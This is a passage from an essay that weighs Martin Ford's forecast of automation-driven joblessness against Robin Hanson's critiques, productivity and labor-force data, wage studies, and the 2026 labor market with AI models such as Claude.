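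Ford's own figures also suggest that an economy can depend heavily on rich customers. In 2015 he wrote that the top 5 percent of American households already accounted for nearly 40 percent of spending. He meant this as a warning, but the economy was growing at the time. The idea of a permanent collapse is therefore the weakest part of his argument. But Hanson's answer is much less comforting than it sounds, because production could stay high while most people lived in poverty.

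### The later exchanges

In October 2011, Ford and Hanson appeared together on *Ideas in Action*, a half-hour public television program hosted by Jim Glassman. In *TV Appearance*, Ford (2011) called it the most in-depth treatment of the subject he had seen. In *Me On Ideas In Action*, Hanson complained that they had just repeated the same main points and that Ford got to say 40 percent more words.

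On the program, Ford and Hanson disagreed mostly about speed. Hanson said that automation had advanced steadily for decades and would go on "slowly chipping away" at human jobs. The economist Arnold Kling, who quoted him on Econlib (2011), objected that an S-shaped curve can look like a straight line for a long time before it turns upward. Hanson replied in the comments that he did expect a sudden speedup within a century, but not soon.

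According to another commenter there, Hanson also said that Watson, IBM's quiz-show computer, would do badly on a different game show. Ford answered, "Most people don't do a different game show." This was a good reply because employers usually pay people for a narrow set of tasks. Large language models have since made Hanson's remark less relevant, because one system can now handle many kinds of work.

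In *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, a review of *Rise of the Robots* for the libertarian magazine Reason, Hanson (2015) disputed four reasons Ford gave for thinking that this time is different. He argued that a well-known estimate that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation came mainly from researchers' subjective labels for 70 occupations, and that stagnant wages and falling employment could have other causes. He added that computers had been getting cheaper for 70 years without a jump in the rate at which they displaced workers, and that impressive demonstrations had misled people before, including himself in the 1980s.

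He also asked why older industries could not hire the people that Google and Facebook did not need. Ford had conceded that rising inequality since 1970 had not reduced spending, but attributed this to household debt. Hanson answered that the increase in debt was small compared with that in inequality. He also noted that Ford eventually accepted that an economy could serve only the very rich, which Ford called "the most frightening scenario of all." In accepting this, Ford largely gave up the claim that inequality must make production collapse.

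Hanson was skeptical enough to bet $1,200 at 12–1 odds that labor's share of American income would not fall below 40 percent by 2025, and it was still above 50 percent that year. But such a large fall would have been extraordinary, and Ford's thesis did not require one so soon. Hanson also calculated that AI might take another two to four centuries to reach human ability, because AI researchers had told him that their fields had covered about 5 to 10 percent of the distance in 20 years. That forecast has held up poorly, since within a decade language models could write working software and hold a conversation on almost any subject.

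According to IEET's *Are We Heading for a Jobless Future?* (2015), Ford answered Hanson's criticism on the podcast Review the Future that May and described a basic income with built-in tiers and incentives. Hanson's review had not changed his mind about demand, and soon afterwards he told National Geographic that people who were unemployed or struggling "simply won't have discretionary income to spend."

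Hanson called the robots "a distraction" from inequality, which he took to be Ford's real concern. His reason was that a government can redistribute income whatever causes the inequality. But in Hanson's model, people prosper after wages collapse only if they own enough capital, and most people own very little. If machines take most jobs, that will be a much stronger reason to redistribute income than today's inequality is.

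## Slow productivity growth and low unemployment as evidence against Ford

Hanson and Ford argued about an economy in which machines already do most of the work. Other critics ask whether the real economy is moving that way, and look first at labor productivity.

Output equals hours worked times output per hour. If output grows by 2 percent a year while automation cuts total hours by 3 percent a year, output per hour must rise by about 5 percent a year, because 1.02 divided by 0.97 is 1.052. After ten years, people would work 26 percent fewer hours and produce 65 percent more per hour.

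The United States in the 2010s had the opposite combination, slow productivity growth and falling unemployment. Atkinson noted in *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics, and the Future of Work* (2017) that productivity had grown by only 1.2 percent a year since 2008, half the rate of 1995 to 2008. At that pace, an economy growing by 2 percent a year needs 0.8 percent more hours of work each year. Unemployment fell from 10 percent after the financial crisis to about 3.5 percent in late 2019. In *Why Robots Will Not Decimate* (2016), the Northwestern University economist Robert Gordon called rapid job creation the "corollary of slow productivity growth" and expected it to continue.

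Most of these critics were attacking the general thesis. ITIF (2013) had put Ford on its list of neo-Luddites, but Atkinson's 2017 essay does not mention him, and neither does a test that the economist Bryan Caplan published on Econlib (2019). Caplan asks readers to sketch the level of technology since 1948 and compare their curve with the unemployment rate, which looks nothing like it. The mismatch is a good answer to anyone who thinks technology has been pushing unemployment up for seventy years, but Ford agrees that it hasn't.

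The productivity test is harder for Ford to avoid, because around 2010 he was saying that the displacement had begun. Americans worked more hours in 2019 than in 2010. Ford could object that official statistics miss some output, such as free online services, but statisticians count hours separately from output. The test cannot show how much work machines will be able to do later.

### Occupations and wages

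If machines were displacing workers unusually fast, the mix of occupations should also be changing unusually fast. Atkinson and John Wu tested this for ITIF in *False Alarmism* (2017), using census data from 1850 to 2015. They added the jobs gained in growing occupations to the jobs lost in shrinking ones and compared the sum with total employment at the start of each decade. This measure of churn exceeded 50 percent in the 1850s and 1860s but was only about 10 percent in the most recent period. They also concluded that technology had never directly created more jobs in a decade than it eliminated. Growth in existing occupations made up the difference.

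The study is strong evidence against the claim that the early 2000s saw exceptional upheaval, but it cannot detect changes within an occupation, such as bank tellers' work shifting to sales. Its last finding also partly supports Ford, who had always said that new industries employ few people. He and Atkinson disagree about whether older industries will keep hiring.

Atkinson's essay also cites some failed forecasts. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, and in 1982 a labor economist thought AI might put 20 percent of the workforce out of work within a generation. These failures are good reasons to distrust predicted dates, including Ford's, but they are weak evidence about what machines can do now. Atkinson himself listed social science research assistants among the workers who would be hard to replace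 with robots, and language models now do much of what those assistants do.

Ford also argued that automation holds down pay. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to labor unions, blames policy instead in *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (2017), a report aimed mainly at newspaper coverage of robots. If automation held wages down, the report argues, wages should have done worst when automation was fastest. But wages rose for most workers from the late 1940s to the mid-1970s and again around 2000, when productivity and investment in equipment and software grew quickly. Wages stagnated from 1973 to 1995 and after 2002, when automation was slower. The institute therefore blames globalization, weaker unions and labor standards, and governments that tolerated too much unemployment.

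The Economic Policy Institute also argues that robots reduced employment less than trade with China did. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American localities where industries used many robots with localities where they used few. Their highest estimate was that robots eliminated 670,000 jobs between 1990 and 2007, or about 40,000 a year. The Institute calculates that trade with China reduced employment by about four times as much each year from 1999 to 2007. It adds that, in Acemoglu and Restrepo's study, other investment in information technology had a neutral or positive effect on jobs.

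This argument about timing is a problem for Ford because his comparison of wages and productivity starts in 1973, just when, by the institute's measure, automation slowed. The 107 percent rise in productivity he cites over forty years averages only 1.8 percent a year. But the institute separates policy from technology too sharply. An employer who can threaten to buy a machine can bargain harder over wages even if he never buys it, so technology may have caused some of workers' loss of bargaining power.

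### Ford's replies

In 2011 Ford thought the productivity figures supported his thesis. His post *Productivity and Employment* reproduces a graph by the economist Jared Bernstein in which productivity and employment rose together for decades until recently, when productivity accelerated and job growth slowed. Bernstein suggested that the relationship might have changed permanently. Ford set the graph beside one from *The Lights in the Tunnel* that follows an average worker using an average machine.

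Ford argued that as machines improved, from water wheels to steam engines to computer-controlled machines, workers became more valuable and their wages rose. But he thought that machines would eventually run themselves, and that workers would add less and less from then on. He expected average incomes to begin falling behind before GDP per person did, because the owners of the machines would gain at first. He did not think the economy would ever reach full automation, because the loss of customers would cause a severe downturn first.

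Ford also argued that even a machine that still needed an operator would become too sophisticated for most people to operate. The first reader to comment answered that tools improve too. A car mechanic can repair a modern engine with diagnostic equipment he could never have designed. That is right about the skills the job requires, but another reader gave a reason the job might not last. This reader replied that the equipment now contains the engineer's knowledge as an algorithm, which is just what a computer needs to do the work without the mechanic.

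Productivity growth later slowed and hiring recovered, so the two lines on the graph did not keep moving apart as Ford's theory required. This makes the graph poor evidence for the theory, and the disappearance of the divergence should count against Ford if the divergence was evidence for his view in 2011.

In 2018 Jacob Morgan, who hosts the podcast *The Future of Work*, asked Ford whether anything had changed his mind since *Rise of the Robots*. Ford answered that the technology had advanced at least as fast as he expected but that the economic situation was "more murky." He admitted that unemployment was "actually quite low," but he found it strange that inflation and interest rates were low too, since economists expect inflation to rise when unemployment falls. He thought inequality was probably part of the reason, and that technology had caused much of the inequality.

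This reply is weak. Ford said that interest rates were at zero, but by then the Federal Reserve had raised its rate above 1 percent. Low inflation has many possible causes, and it didn't last. In 2022 American inflation passed 9 percent while unemployment stayed below 4 percent. The reply also doesn't explain why displaced workers were so hard to find.

In the same interview, Ford doubted that Amazon could keep hiring so many warehouse workers, because robots would soon learn to pick items off shelves. Robots in Amazon's most advanced warehouses can now do this, according to the extract from his 2026 edition in In These Times. Amazon has more than a million robots, and according to the extract they will soon outnumber its human workers. So the company still employs over a million people, up from a total workforce of about 566,000 at the end of 2017. Ford was right about the robots, but Amazon's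 sales grew so much that it also needed far more people.

#### Weak demand

Ford's more direct explanation for slow productivity growth is weak demand. Firms produce only what they can sell, so productivity statistics reflect demand as well as technology, and people who lose their wages buy less. As he told National Geographic in 2015, "there will be less and less demand." On this view, economists might never see a surge in productivity, because the layoffs that should produce it also reduce consumer spending.

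But weak demand usually lowers hours along with output. If a factory sells 10 percent less and cuts hours by 10 percent, output per hour stays the same. If it also installs machines that replace workers, output per hour rises. Weak demand reduces productivity directly only when firms keep staff they don't need, which is the opposite of what Ford fears. It can also discourage firms from buying new machines, but then automation is slow.

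If hours fell by 3 percent a year while productivity grew by only 1.2 percent, output would shrink by about 1.8 percent a year. This is close to the spiral Ford describes, and the productivity test would not detect it. But the American economy grew in the 2010s, so this did not happen then.

#### Displaced workers in low-productivity jobs

A defender of Ford could better explain slow productivity growth by looking at where displaced workers go. Suppose 50 people work in factories, each producing $100 of goods an hour, and 50 work in services, each producing $20. New machines then let 25 factory workers make what 50 made before.

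| | Before | Displaced workers stay unemployed | Displaced workers move to services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Service workers | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Total output per hour | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,500 |
| Output per hour worked | $60 | $80 | $65 |

Factory productivity has doubled. If the displaced workers stay unemployed, productivity in the whole economy rises by a third, which would be obvious. If they move to services, it rises by only 8 percent. If they crowd the service sector so much that output per worker there falls to $15 an hour, it rises by 2 percent.

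Slow productivity growth is therefore compatible with rapid automation in some industries, but only if the people who lose their jobs find others. That outcome is consistent with Ford's argument about pay but not with his argument about unemployment. Millions of people working for less would be a serious problem, but it would call for different remedies, such as wage subsidies and stronger unions, and it would not be the jobless economy of his subtitle.

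#### People who have stopped looking

The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it can fall because some of them give up. The early warning signs that You On AI Field Guide's *Martin Ford* attributes to Ford include falling labor force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) and graduates working in jobs that don't need a degree.

There was evidence for this reply in the 2010s. A reader of Caplan's post on Econlib pointed out that labor force participation among men of prime working age had fallen from 97.3 percent in 1960 to 88 percent in 2014. The fall was steepest among men with no more than a high school education, and according to a White House report the reader cited, weaker demand for their labor was an important cause. Other readers objected that women's participation had risen over much of the same period, and that disability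 benefits and working wives had made it easier for men to stay out of work. All of these explanations may be partly true. The decline was gradual and began long before computers were common, so machine learning cannot have started it.

The more recent figures are worse for Ford. Between 2000 and 2016, the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job fell by 4.1 percentage points. Robots might explain about a third of a point of that fall, on Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate. But by 2016 the share had already regained 3.5 points from its low after the financial crisis, and by mid-2026 it was close to its highest level in decades. If technology had been driving people out of the labor force, the effect should have grown stronger during those years.

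Job quality is harder to measure. An unemployed accountant who starts driving a taxi is no longer counted as unemployed, and his lower income may be the only sign of the change. Because he has found work, Ford can use his case to show that automation harms people, but not that it leaves them jobless.

### Can data about the past refute a forecast?

Ford could dismiss this evidence by repeating his complaint that economists' data are always out of date. He has a point, because past data can't reveal much about the effects of a machine that doesn't exist yet. Someone studying American horses in 1900 would have found that their numbers had risen along with the railways, because horses carried goods to and from the station. That relationship was real, but it ended within about twenty years, once trucks and tractors could do the same work.

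But Ford cannot reasonably accept the figures in bad years, as he did in 2010 and 2011, and dismiss them as backward-looking in good ones. A fair test would leave the date open but specify what should happen once machines can do a given kind of work. If Ford is right, the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs should fall and stay down when the economy recovers. Also, either productivity should grow much faster than 2 percent a year or output should shrink. If AI can do most office work cheaply for ten years and neither of these things happens, his thesis is wrong. Layoffs at particular companies, or even the disappearance of whole occupations, would not prove him right.

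### The labor market in 2026

By this standard, Ford's forecast had not come true by mid-2026. American unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, a level the Federal Reserve considers full employment, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. Lichtenberg takes these figures from the July essay by McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics. McCrory also found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, than among workers whose jobs include few. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now," he wrote, at least not because of AI.

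McCrory works for a company with an interest in calming the public, but his conclusion contradicts its chief executive, Amodei. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. That period lasts until 2030, so he may still be right, but unemployment had not moved toward that range by the summer of 2026.

If AI mainly led firms to hire fewer beginners, McCrory's comparison might not show it, because the official figures classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never had a job does not count as an unemployed accountant or programmer. Such graduates would still appear in the overall unemployment rate if they were looking for work, but the American labor force is about 170 million people, so even a million of them would add only about 0.6 percentage points.

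AI may have had only a small effect on unemployment so far because it takes over tasks more easily than jobs, as Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggests. McCrory found no occupation in the Labor Department's database in which Claude handles every task, and people with more expertise got better results from it. Ford replies in the extract from his new edition that AI need only automate "a large fraction of the tasks" to threaten a job. If it does 60 percent of the work of ten people, four people can do the rest.

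That is true if the firm's output stays the same. In May 2026 Amodei described how output could grow instead, with AI doing 90 percent of a job and people becoming ten times as productive at the remaining 10 percent. But for everybody to keep their jobs, customers would have to buy ten times as much. This might happen with software, which firms have never had enough of, but it is hard to imagine with tax returns. A month later Amodei again warned that lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology.

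Ford is no less certain about the outcome. In June 2026 he told the Danish newspaper Børsen that a significant part of society would inevitably be unable to find traditional work in the long run, according to pb.pl's *Początek końca kapitalizmu* (2026), a Polish version of the interview. He could not imagine which new jobs would replace so many lost ones. He gave no date in the interview, and in his new edition he writes that the timing of white-collar job losses depends largely on progress in AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

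Ford set a more specific condition in his August 2026 interview, that models must first learn on the job. A new employee learns over several months which customers complain and whom to ask when the records are wrong, but a model that cannot retain such lessons needs somebody to supply them each time. This is a plausible reason why impressive systems have displaced so few people. Low unemployment in 2026 therefore does not refute Ford's current forecast, but he also could not count a rise in unemployment as confirmation until models can learn this way.
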